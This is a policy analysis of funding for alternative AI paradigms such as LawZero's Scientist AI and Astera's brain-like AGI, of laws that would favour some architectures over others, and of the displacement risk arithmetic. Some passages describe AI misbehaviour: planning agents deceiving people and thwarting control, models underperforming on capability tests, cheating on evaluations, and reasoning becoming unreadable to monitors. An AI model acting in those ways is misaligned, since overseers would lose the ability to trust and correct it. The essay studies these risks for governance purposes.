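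The two governments committed the money before LawZero had a working product. LawZero's strongest published result was the formal safety argument of July 2026, which concerns a single component. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with guardrails for other companies' models.

The ministers had aims besides safety. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the investment would strengthen "sovereign AI capacity", and the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, mentioned good jobs. Their German colleague, Karsten Wildberger, compared paradigms when he called Scientist AI an alternative to "potentially uncontrollable autonomous AI agents", but he too spoke of technological sovereignty. Solomon and Wildberger had launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February, according to the Government of Canada's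 *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

Governments' motives for funding LawZero would matter if Scientist AI turned out to be safe but much less useful than American agents. A government that mainly wanted safety might keep paying for the guardrail, while one that mainly wanted a national AI industry might ask LawZero to build an agent. LawZero says it is a non-profit partly to insulate itself from government pressure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. If Canada and Germany pay the full amount, they will have provided more than four-fifths of the money LawZero has announced.

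Even this much money may not be enough for Bengio's purpose. The four big technology companies spend as much on buildings and equipment in about two and a half hours. LawZero also faces the rapid progress that led ARIA to cancel its competition. If LawZero needs two years to match today's best agents, and agents double in ability every six months on some scale, the newest agents will by then be sixteen times as capable as the ones it set out to monitor. It could keep pace by converting each new open model, but the guardrail would then inherit that model's behaviours.

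By Dalrymple's reasoning, LawZero should spend its money on what companies are unlikely to supply. Companies will probably keep producing smarter models, but they have less reason to label training data by who claimed what, or to keep the effects of a model's answers from influencing its training. A large dataset labelled by source would be useful even if LawZero never trained a frontier model itself.

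Bengio is also campaigning for other companies to slow down. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (November 2026), he says he wants companies, governments and AI laboratory staff to stop developing ever more capable systems. A slowdown would give LawZero's guardrail a better chance of catching up.

### Astera

Much more money is going to the paradigm that Byrnes considers especially dangerous. Astera, a philanthropic organisation co-founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, funds outside research and also does its own. In February 2026, McCaleb said in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* that Astera had committed more than $1 billion to the effort over the coming decade (McCaleb, 2026). That is about as much as LeCun's AMI Labs raised in a single round.

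George, whom Byrnes had urged to work on motives before the cortex, now leads the team that builds AI systems. The neuroscientist Doris Tsao leads another that studies how the brain produces perception and thought. McCaleb hopes Tsao's discoveries will suggest designs to George's team, and that the team's engineering problems will raise new questions about the brain.

McCaleb says the work will accelerate "safe, efficient and aligned AGI". He points out that nobody knows how to keep current systems' goals aligned with human values in situations unlike those they were trained on, or how to reliably interpret their decisions. He expects brain-inspired systems to be "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive".

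The research Astera describes is mostly about making AI more capable. Astera's *Neuro-AI* lists six problems that the team is working on:

- how an agent keeps learning from experience as its environment changes
- how it works out which actions led to a rare reward
- how higher-level planning arises
- what structures advanced reasoning needs
- how to learn layered world models efficiently
- what the neocortex can teach engineers about flexible planning and learning from little data

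None of these is about what an agent should find rewarding. The second comes closest, but it is about how a learner uses a reward it has already received. All six belong largely to what Byrnes calls the learning subsystem. The team also measures its progress on tasks where people do much better than current AI, which is a sensible way to measure intelligence but not motives.

Astera presents the list as examples, so it may also be funding safety work not on it, and it has employed Byrnes as a research fellow. McCaleb could also argue that the architecture is the safety work, because a system that keeps learning might cope better with unfamiliar situations than one that stopped learning when its training ended. But an AI that thinks like a person may not care about people, as Byrnes's example of sociopaths suggests. The claim that brain-like AI will be naturally aligned requires an explanation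 of where its values would come from, which McCaleb doesn't give.

He also commits the project to open science, arguing that many people working across the field will make more progress on AGI than people "locking insights away". If George is right that brain-like AI will develop gradually, publication would let more people find its flaws, but if Byrnes is right, a published cortical algorithm could let a small team build a superintelligence. Astera's average annual budget of $100 million would pay for more than six times the research Byrnes thinks that would take. On his view, the promise of openness therefore makes the funding more dangerous, though Astera's researchers don't have to publish to keep their funding and could presumably withhold a result that alarmed them.

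### Comparing the funders

Most philanthropic money for AI safety doesn't favour one paradigm. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 giving at $400 million and Schmidt Sciences' at $10 million. Its forecasts for 2026 are $1 billion and $20 million. Both funders have supported LawZero, but they spread their 2025 money over 226 and 27 grants respectively.

Governments also fund research on alignment and on new AI methods without choosing a design. In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced C$1 million for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment research, paid through CIFAR, the institute that backed neural networks in 2004. Canada has other safety spending too, but its commitment to LawZero is 150 times as large. In March 2026 Germany's research ministry opened a call for new foundations for AI methods (BMFTR, *New Funding Strengthens the Foundations of Artificial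 Intelligence*, 2026). A call of this kind can support several alternatives at once, which seems sensible for a government that doesn't know which is best.

The table covers only funders that back a particular approach.

| Funder | Amount | Period | What it backs | How the money should reduce risk | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA | £59 million | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 | At first, AI behind gatekeepers; now verification tools for any AI | At first, by winning support for gatekeepers; now by making critical systems harder to attack | Cancelled two funding rounds; is building the tools |
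| LawZero's early donors | Over $35 million | From June 2025 | Scientist AI | By demonstrating a method that others will pay to scale up | A formal safety argument and much larger government backing |
| Canada and Germany | Up to C$300 million | Announced September 2026, with no end date | Scientist AI | By providing guardrails and a trustworthy alternative to agents | None yet; first products planned for 2027 |
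| Astera | Over $1 billion | About ten years from 2026 | Brain-like AGI | By finding designs that are naturally better aligned | New research leaders; no sign yet whether such designs are safer |

ARIA's first plan needed governments and companies to accept gatekeepers, and ARIA lowered its ambitions when that seemed unlikely. LawZero's plan needs the companies that build agents, or their customers, to install its guardrail. McCaleb's plan requires less cooperation, because a brain-like AGI that worked well would attract users on its own. But if he is wrong about the AGI's motives, its success would add to the danger.

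In 2025, the foundation's fifty million dollars would have nearly tripled LawZero's launch budget. It is now less than a quarter of what Canada and Germany have promised, and about six months of Astera's spending, so a general grant to LawZero or Astera would change little. The foundation could instead ask LawZero to build and publish the labelled dataset, so that companies could try the method on their own models. If it wants to support brain research, it could pay a few neuroscientists to study how the brain calculates its rewards, since that question isn't on Astera's list.

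## Laws that would favour some architectures over others

Grants can make a safer paradigm more attractive, and laws can make a riskier one more expensive or forbid it. Legislators are usually reluctant to single out a design, because lawyers have long preferred technology-neutral rules. *Is There a There There?*, a 2001 article on internet law, explains that such rules rest on core principles that people can adapt as technology changes. Under a neutral rule, a hospital is responsible for a fatal dose whether a language model or a doctor chose it.

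*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes the problems with regulating a technique instead of its consequences. Suppose a state requires a licence for any language model that orders medicines. The rule covers a simple language model that restocks aspirin, but misses a planner with a written-down objective that chooses chemotherapy doses. A company could also avoid the licence by replacing its language model with the planner. The paper borrows the legal scholar Dan Burk's term "perverse innovations" for products that obey the text of a rule but defeat its purpose. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and would leave new technologies mostly to judges, who develop general law case by case.

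Judges can do this when harms are small enough to learn from. If a patient dies, a court can compensate the family, and other hospitals will take note. If people permanently lose control of an AI system, there will be no court case to learn from. Regulators who want to prevent this have to act earlier, when they can see only the system's design, training and test results. It is also easier to see when specific rules are out of date, which gives legislators a reason to revise them, whereas judges may stretch a general rule to cover machines its drafters never imagined.

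### What current rules favour

*Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) describes the definition of AI in the EU's AI Act as surprisingly technology-neutral. Other parts of the EU's rules are less neutral. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's guidelines normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission regards generating language as a strong sign of generality. A model that only transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose, but a model trained with fewer operations can if it does many kinds of task well.

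Companies must also evaluate any general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk", reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, regulators presume that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A company can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model trained with fewer operations if it is just as capable. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply.

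California passed a law on frontier models in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same definitions, thresholds and structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, if their training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. In Illinois, these larger developers will also need an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Fines in Illinois go up to $1 million for a first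 violation and $3 million for later ones.

These rules all favour designs that need little computing power, though none of them bans a design. If a 2022 language model took 10²⁵ operations, the brain-like AGI that Byrnes expects would take a thousandth as many, or 10²². That is a tenth of the amount at which the EU normally classes a model as general-purpose, and one ten-thousandth of the state threshold. A gaming graphics card that does 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 3,000 years to reach even 10²⁵.

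The Commission could still designate the brain-like AGI, but only after somebody noticed what it could do, which might be late if Byrnes is right about how quickly superintelligence would follow. California's regulators have no such power. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but the legislature would have to adopt them. In the law's opening findings, legislators acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require new legislation.

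| Kind of system | EU systemic-risk rules (10²⁵) | State laws (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| Leading language model agent | Yes | Yes, if training passes the line |
| Brain-like AGI trained on one graphics card | Only if the Commission designates it | No |
| Explicit-utility agent with a large, general world model | Probably | Yes, if training passes the line |
| Warehouse planner with a written objective | No | No |
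| Goal-free predictor trained from scratch on most of the world's text | Probably | Yes, if training passes the line |

The makers of a goal-free predictor would therefore have much the same duties in Europe as the makers of an agent. LawZero could try to rebut the presumption, but it would struggle to argue that its predictor was less capable than other models, because a predictor used as a guardrail has to be as smart as the agent it checks. It is unclear whether the Commission would accept that a model without goals poses no systemic risk. In the United States, LawZero would avoid the heavier duties because its revenue is too low. Astera, which funds brain-like AGI, would probably avoid them too.

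A compute threshold could also encourage designs whose reasoning is less visible, such as looped transformers, which seem to need much less computation than ordinary ones. If they saved 60% in training, a company that needed 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations for an ordinary model would need 6 × 10²⁵ for a looped one, and the state laws would not cover the looped model.

### A ban on long-term planning agents

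Some researchers want the law to target dangerous designs directly. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), including Bengio and Russell, propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. These systems choose plans by how well they expect each plan to serve a goal over a long period. The paper argues that such an agent would have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this. A law that relied on testing could therefore approve the most dangerous agents. Governments would enforce the ban by requiring developers to report what they build and by strictly controlling the resources that such agents need.

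This ban would cover capable explicit-utility agents, brain-like AGI and language model agents trained to pursue long-term goals, but a goal-free predictor would stay legal. It would favour Scientist AI more strongly than any other proposed law, though the article came out a year before Bengio launched LawZero.

A court would have to decide how long "long-term" is. In reinforcement learning, rewards discounted by γ at each step lose most of their weight after about

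1 / (1 − γ)

steps. With γ = 0.99 that is 100 steps, which is less than two minutes if each step takes a second, but more than three months if each takes a day. A legal limit would therefore have to specify the length of a step as well as γ. A developer could get around it by training an agent only on one-day tasks and having it leave notes for the next day's agent. Controls on resources would work for agents that need a data centre, but not for a brain-like AGI that anyone could train on a gaming card.

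### Limits on combining autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute takes a more gradual approach in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay he wrote in a personal capacity. He would classify systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence.

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of them | Nothing | Nothing |
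| Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Stricter safety case, with a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| Above 10²⁷ training operations, or 10²⁰ operations a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

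Aguirre would have the United States first impose the limits on computation in the last row, then negotiate an agreement with China and other countries, under an international agency. Large clusters of chips would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep running. Companies often train a small model on a larger one's output, which is called distillation. Aguirre would count the computation used to train the larger model toward the smaller model's total computation. New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, but the amended definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* omit this provision.

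A brain-like AGI would be strong in all three respects, so Aguirre's scheme would cover it no matter how little computation it used. But its makers would have to ask for approval before training it, when they might not know whether it would work. Aguirre concedes that limits on computation might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems.

The scheme would favour a goal-free predictor only if regulators classified it as weak in autonomy. Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if people can easily make it carry out many-step tasks without much supervision. A few lines of code can make a predictor do this, so a published predictor might belong in the strictest category short of a ban. A predictor that LawZero kept on its own computers, with the harm check always running, would have a stronger case for lighter rules.

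### Liability that rises with autonomy

Aguirre also proposes strict liability for systems that combine the three strengths, so companies would pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Under safe harbours, ordinary liability would apply to systems that are weak, narrow or passive, or whose developers can guarantee that they are safe. Courts would do most of the enforcement, and an agency or an approved auditor would decide who qualifies for a safe harbour.

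Suppose a hospital supplier can sell either an agent or a passive tool. The agent earns $500,000 more a year, but has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. If victims can prove negligence in only one case out of five, the supplier expects to pay $200,000 a year under ordinary liability, so it sells the agent. Under strict liability it expects to pay $1 million a year, so it sells the passive tool, without any official having to decide which design is better.

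Strict liability works less well for the largest harms. A company worth $10 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay at most 1% of it, so it has far too little reason to be careful. Aguirre therefore also proposes personal liability for executives and board members in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties for the worst cases.

His safe harbours would also let a brain-like AGI avoid strict liability. A developer could claim one for any model whose computation was at most a tenth of the limits, just by supplying credible estimates. A brain-like AGI trained with 10²² operations would qualify easily, however autonomous it was. Regulators could fix this by also requiring the developer to show that the system was passive or narrow.

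### Counting actions

*Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, proposes that regulators focus on the sequences of actions an agent carries out autonomously. A threshold on training computation does not account for abilities a model gains by using more computation while it runs. A rule requiring human approval after every hundred actions would treat all four kinds of system alike and would cover a predictor run in a loop.

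An agent could evade such a rule by writing a program that does a thousand things, because running the program counts as one action. A company could also hire someone to approve hundreds of requests an hour without reading them. Regulators would have to check how approvals are given as well as count them.

### Duties to keep reasoning readable

Much of the safety case for language models depends on people being able to read their reasoning, and a law could protect that ability directly. Redwood Research has proposed that companies report how much computation a model can do without writing anything readable. A law could make this mandatory for frontier developers. Outside auditors could check the figures, and a regulator could demand a justification for any large increase.

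Regulators already have some of the powers such laws would give them. The European Commission's guidelines require companies to document a general-purpose model's architecture and give the documents to the EU's AI Office on request, so officials could ask how many loops a model uses. If a large developer promised in its safety framework to keep its models' reasoning readable, New York's attorney general could fine it for breaking that promise. But the developer can change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

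A company could also technically comply while its models gradually shifted to text that nobody could follow, because Redwood's measure doesn't cover legibility. The duty would also favour ordinary language models, which would pass the test, over brain-like learners or planners that work on their own internal states, which would fail it because they do nearly all their thinking out of sight. That would be reasonable if readable reasoning is the best safeguard available, but it would also disadvantage any design that is safe for another reason, such as having no goals.

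### Softer tools

Governments can also favour a design through what they buy, without regulating everyone. A state that buys AI agents for its hospitals could accept only those that run behind a gatekeeper, or those with reasoning that auditors can read. This would affect only the companies that want the contract, and they might build a special version for the state and sell a different one to everyone else.

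Standards could have a wider effect. In all three states, large developers must explain in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards. If a standards body adopted a limit on unwritten reasoning, these developers would have to explain how they dealt with it, even if no new law were passed.

A safe harbour rewards a safety feature by reducing some other legal burden. Under Aguirre's version, for example, developers of the provably safe systems that Dalrymple hopes for would have a commercial advantage over companies that can't guarantee safety.

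Public computing could help designs that companies neglect. California's law sets up a consortium to plan a public computing facility, CalCompute. New York's law exempts academic research at the state's universities and the Empire AI consortium. Neither measure favours a safer design by itself. If officials allocated computing time on scientific merit alone, the cortical learning research that Byrnes wants to delay would probably do well.

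### What American states can do

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law as of early December 2026, as Keith (2026) notes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In February the White House opposed a Utah bill with the same thresholds as California's, and the bill later died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

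The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that it would cover only developers who train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would miss a brain-like AGI for the same reason the state laws do. As introduced in July, the bill would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. A state probably couldn't require companies to report unwritten reasoning, but it might still be able to ban a type of agent, since the bill doesn't list bans among the measures it would block. The bill would not affect state procurement.

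In November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may move faster.

### Defining an agent

The state laws cover AI models with any level of autonomy and any objectives, "explicit or implicit", so applying them doesn't require deciding whether a system is an agent. Cohen's ban and Aguirre's tiers would both require that decision, and companies would stand to gain or lose a lot of money from it.

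Regulators could test what a system does instead of how it works, but the results depend on the method. Suppose a law applied to any system that can work alone for more than 40 hours. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating. OpenAI would argue for the lower figure and a cautious regulator for the higher one. A company could also train its model to underperform in the test. Legislators could reduce the problem by putting the burden of proof on developers, as Aguirre does with his safe harbours. An ambiguous system would then count as an agent until its developer showed otherwise.

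### Changes after approval

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a customer could use nearly 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, perhaps enough to turn a cautious predictor into a capable agent, without exceeding that threshold. Code that runs the predictor in a loop uses no training computation, so it doesn't count towards the threshold.

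The guidelines aren't binding, and the threshold protects small companies that make harmless adjustments. But a rule about design would need a different test, such as whether the change lets the system take new actions or trains it on outcomes. In all three states a developer must publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified model, but the developer writes the framework that explains what counts as substantial.

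### Moving abroad

A company can't avoid the existing rules just by moving its laboratory. New York's law applies to models that anyone develops, deploys or operates in the state, and the EU's rules apply to foreign companies that put their models on the European market. To avoid both, OpenAI would have to give up its customers in New York and the EU.

Laws are much harder to enforce against a laboratory with no customers. A group that wanted to build a banned planning agent could train it in a country without the ban and use it privately until it was ready. Aguirre proposes that countries in an international agreement restrict exports of advanced chips to countries outside it, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs. This would hold back large language models far more than a brain-like AGI that needs only a graphics card people already own.

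### Fixing a mistake in place

A law could also lock in a mistaken ranking of paradigms. In 2023, someone who accepted Christiano's argument might have drafted a law with strict rules for agents trained from start to finish on results and an exemption for language models. That exemption would now cover GPT-5.6 Sol, because companies still call such systems language models but have changed how they train them. A safer law would have exempted systems whose individual steps a person has approved, because Sol would not qualify.

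Regulators are often slow to correct even a simple number. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations dates from 2023. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to an update although experts and governments had urged one. The threshold was still in force in July, even though the Act requires the Commission to amend it when necessary. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026, and a new company could match it without triggering the presumption.

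Legislators could make a rule about design expire after a few years unless they renew it. The Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, who wrote his state's failed bill, opposes a federal proposal to block state AI rules for three years because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Three years could also be too long for a rule that favours one architecture. But a short-lived rule is a weak incentive. A chip manufacturer, for example, would have little reason to design a new chip for a paradigm whose legal advantage might end before the chip went on sale.

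## Whether backing an alternative replaces the leading paradigm or adds a rival

The simple risk model counted only the paradigm that arrives first. That makes sense if the safer paradigm displaces the riskier one. But developers may build both, and the paradigm the foundation promoted then becomes a second technology for companies and governments to race over.

### The arithmetic of two frontiers

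Suppose again that the safer paradigm carries a 0.15 risk of catastrophe and the riskier one 0.30. If developers build both and the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.70 = 0.595, so the combined risk is 0.405. If the foundation had done nothing and developers had built only the riskier paradigm, the risk would have been 0.30.

If d is the chance of displacement, promoting the safer paradigm gives a total risk of

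0.15 · d + 0.405 · (1 − d)

which is below 0.30 only if d is more than about 41%.

The safer system could also help without displacing anything, by checking what the riskier one does. If that cuts the riskier system's danger by a fraction k, the total risk is

1 − 0.85 × (1 − 0.30 × (1 − k))

and this too is below 0.30 only if k is more than about 41%. The thresholds match because removing a danger 41% of the time lowers the average as much as shrinking it by 41% every time. Both equal the odds of catastrophe from the new system divided by the odds from the old one:

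(0.15 / 0.85) ÷ (0.30 / 0.70) ≈ 0.41

Together, a 25% chance of displacement and a 25% cut in the riskier system's danger when both systems exist bring the total to 0.293, which is just enough.

| Risk from the added system | Risk if developers build both | Displacement, or cut in the other's risk, needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.314 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 0.335 | 12% |
| 0.15 | 0.405 | 41% |
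| 0.25 | 0.475 | 78% |
| 0.30 | 0.510 | 100% |

Treating the two risks as independent is a strong assumption. If both come mostly from the same careless companies, which would mishandle any powerful system, they overlap. With complete overlap, building both architectures is no worse than building the riskier one alone, so even a small chance of displacing the leading paradigm is worth having. Competition, however, would increase the total risk. If a race between the two camps raised each risk by a fifth, the total would be about 0.475, and the alternative would need a 54% chance of displacing the leading paradigm for the foundation's support to break even.

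The calculation also assumes that the riskier paradigm will be developed anyway and that nobody would build the safer one without the foundation. If other investors would have built the safer one regardless, the grant causes neither the second frontier nor any displacement.

### New money and new people

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, shows how this can happen without any foundation. It was less than three months old when it raised $1.03 billion in March, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Sacra's *AMI Labs* lists Toyota Ventures and the Dassault family's industrial group among the investors. A carmaker has uses for a robot that understands physical objects, so at least some of this money would probably not have gone to a chatbot company. Jeff Bezos's investment office helped lead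 the round, and he has also backed Flourish, a neuroscience company.

Nvidia and Samsung invested too. Both sell hardware to the companies that build language models, so they would profit from a second line of AI development and have no reason to want the first to end. The sum is also too small to have noticeably reduced anyone's budget for language models, since the four largest technology companies spend that much in about 12 hours.

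The evidence of displacement is better for staff. Louis Castricato left Brown University in his eighth year of studying language models and started Overworld, which builds world models. He told AP's *All the world’s a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building ‘physical AI’* (2026) that real fundamental research on language models was over and "Now it’s just applications". LeCun came from Meta. Dileep George, who now leads Astera's AI work, came from Google DeepMind, as did Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, who will lead the development of Astera's world models, McCaleb says. Each move left one person fewer at a large AI company or in language model research. But Castricato thought his field had run out of basic questions, and George was already working on memory and planning at DeepMind, so language model research may not have lost much.

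The new frontier also brings in people who had no part in the old one. According to Mint's *Bots in the real world*, the food delivery company DoorDash pays its couriers to film themselves folding laundry and washing dishes so it can sell the recordings to robotics firms.

Large companies have since begun to buy companies that develop the alternatives. In September, the chip manufacturer AMD agreed to buy World Labs, the world-model company founded by Fei-Fei Li (World Labs, 2026). KultureGeek's *AMD rachète World Labs pour 8,2 milliards de dollars et contrer Nvidia* reports a price of $8.2 billion in shares for a company of about 70 people. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, wants to learn what hardware future models will need. If AMD succeeds, world models will get the suitable chips that unusual designs have lacked, but AMD will go on selling chips for language models.

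### Capability spillover

Promoting an alternative paradigm can also strengthen the leading one. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements and turned language models into usable chatbots. Christiano and other researchers developed it largely to get AI systems to do what people want when nobody can write the goal down. It worked, and it also made the models much easier to sell. Christiano has defended the research, partly because he thinks others would soon have developed the method anyway.

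Unlike the other effects, spillover can do harm even if nobody builds the alternative. Suppose the foundation's preferred laboratory fails, but its published work helps language model companies build more dangerous agents, raising their risk from 0.30 to 0.33. The foundation has then increased the risk by a tenth without producing a safer paradigm. If the laboratory succeeds and developers build both paradigms, spillover raises the total risk from 0.405 to about 0.43 and the break-even chance of displacement to 47%.

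Astera's promise of open publication matters because companies that sell language model agents could use parts of its work. Lázaro-Gredilla's world models are meant for long-range planning, which McCaleb lists among the things current AI systems do badly, and these companies are eager to fix that weakness. They could adopt a published planning method without adopting any other findings about the brain, including whatever George's team might learn about motives.

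### Hybrids

The most likely result may be a mixture of the two paradigms, because a world model can make predictions for an agent that somebody else designed. A company could keep its language model for talking to customers and writing code, and use a world model to plan a robot's movements.

Some people think a mixture of the leading paradigm and an alternative would be safer than the alternative alone. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that developers could train a brain-like algorithm on far more imitation of human behaviour than any brain gets, perhaps 10²⁶ operations' worth, and that the system would then improve more gradually, leaving people more time to react. Byrnes expects a sudden jump in capability partly because he doubts that imitation would add much to such an algorithm.

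The hybrid could also lose the main safety advantage of language models. AMI Labs says its models make predictions "in representation space", meaning as lists of numbers that stand for the situation. If a language model agent handed its planning to such a component, the log would show the request and the chosen plan, but not the alternatives the component considered or why it rejected them. The hybrid might not have LeCun's editable cost function either.

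### National rivalry

Governments that are behind in one kind of AI have a reason to start competing in another. According to Mint, China lags much less in world models than it did in language models. Alibaba, Tencent and Nvidia all released world models within the same two weeks this year, and Tencent's was open source.

VKTR presents Paris-based AMI as a European counter to Silicon Valley. The French state investment bank Bpifrance and Singapore's state-owned Temasek both invested in it. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* reports LeCun's argument that open-source AI helps countries that want technological sovereignty. The Canadian and German ministers made a similar argument when they backed LawZero. A country that funds an alternative so as to depend less on American companies doesn't need those companies to abandon their own approach, and they have no reason to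 do so, though they will have a reason to copy the alternative if it succeeds.

### Paradigms lying around

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander describes when companies would switch paradigms. He answers people who say that language models can't become general AI and that general AI must therefore be far away. He grants their premise for the sake of argument and asks how long a replacement would take.

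He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which a thing will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a paradigm has led for T years, the chance that something replaces it within the next t years is

t / (T + t)

Alexander estimates that because transformers are nine years old, there is an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, there is an even chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. Even a sceptic about language models should therefore take the possibility of general AI around 2030 seriously. Alexander also doesn't expect a long wait between invention and use. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but he thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centres needed for that now exist.

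His other argument is more relevant to the foundation. He expects the leading companies not to risk pursuing anything else while language models keep improving with scale. If the improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they "already have lying around", and then progress will continue from where it left off.

If he is right, replacing the leading paradigm is nearly impossible before progress stalls and quite likely afterwards, but today's leading companies will choose the replacement, and they will pick whatever restores progress fastest. A grant made now would give them one more option. Suppose that after a stall companies would need two years to find a replacement, or six months if the foundation's prototype existed. At the earlier value of 0.01 for each lost year, the prototype adds 0.015 to the risk. If the paradigms differ in risk by 0.15,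 the prototype is worth making only if it raises the chance that companies pick the safer one by at least ten percentage points.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten objected to several steps in Alexander's argument, including his use of Lindy's law on a single interval. Anyone who had used the law five minutes after the release of GPT-1 would have expected a revolution in another five minutes. His earlier Astral Codex Ten essay, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, presents the law as a default for true ignorance, and one reader showed that it follows from a particular prior over how long things last. But people know a good deal about the history of AI, so the law is probably a poor guide to the exact years, though the argument about companies doesn't depend on it.

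Another reader pointed out that smaller laboratories, with hundreds of millions of dollars instead of billions, can't compete on scale and so already have good reason to try unusual designs. Plenty of proposals may therefore exist without the foundation's help, or the easy ones may already have failed.

A reader also predicted that a stall would set off an economic crash and cut AI spending by orders of magnitude, leaving too little money to scale up the new paradigm. Someone replied that when scaling seemed to stall briefly around 2024, the economy waited to see what happened, and that people would still want more data centres for existing models. Another person thought companies would notice the problem first in their largest training runs and keep improving existing models with further training, so the change would be gradual, taking 6 to 12 months. In that case the foundation's prototype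 would save companies only a few months and so do less harm.

Alexander may be wrong that the big companies won't look elsewhere while scaling works. Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent already build world models, and none of them has given up language models to do it. They can afford both, which suggests that a rival paradigm can develop before scaling stalls, although replacing language models might have to wait until it does.

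### OpenAI and Anthropic

People worried about AI have founded rivals to the leading developers. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, partly because they didn't want Google to control the most powerful AI. Slow Boring's *It's not "bad marketing" from A.I. companies* says the founders sincerely believed, long before they had a product, that AI might lead to human extinction. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI had become too focused on ordinary commercial uses.

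This history can be read as a warning that backing an alternative may add a rival instead of replacing the leader. Google invented the transformer but was cautious about releasing chatbots until OpenAI's ChatGPT made it hurry, and in 2023 it merged its two AI laboratories. Anthropic set out to be the careful developer and became another very large competitor. Musk gave safety as a reason for founding xAI in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, named his new company Safe Superintelligence in 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence each added a developer without removing one. If we assume beforehand that every rate of displacement is equally likely, four failures in a row leave only a 7% chance that the true rate is above 41%.

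On the other reading, the newcomers made everyone else safer. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its precautions to the abilities of its models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within nine months. Anthropic's researchers also did some of the best work on understanding how neural networks work internally. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a slower race, rivals answered him, as they probably wouldn't have answered the head of a think tank. Google already had the transformer, so language models would have been developed anyway, perhaps by companies less concerned about the danger.

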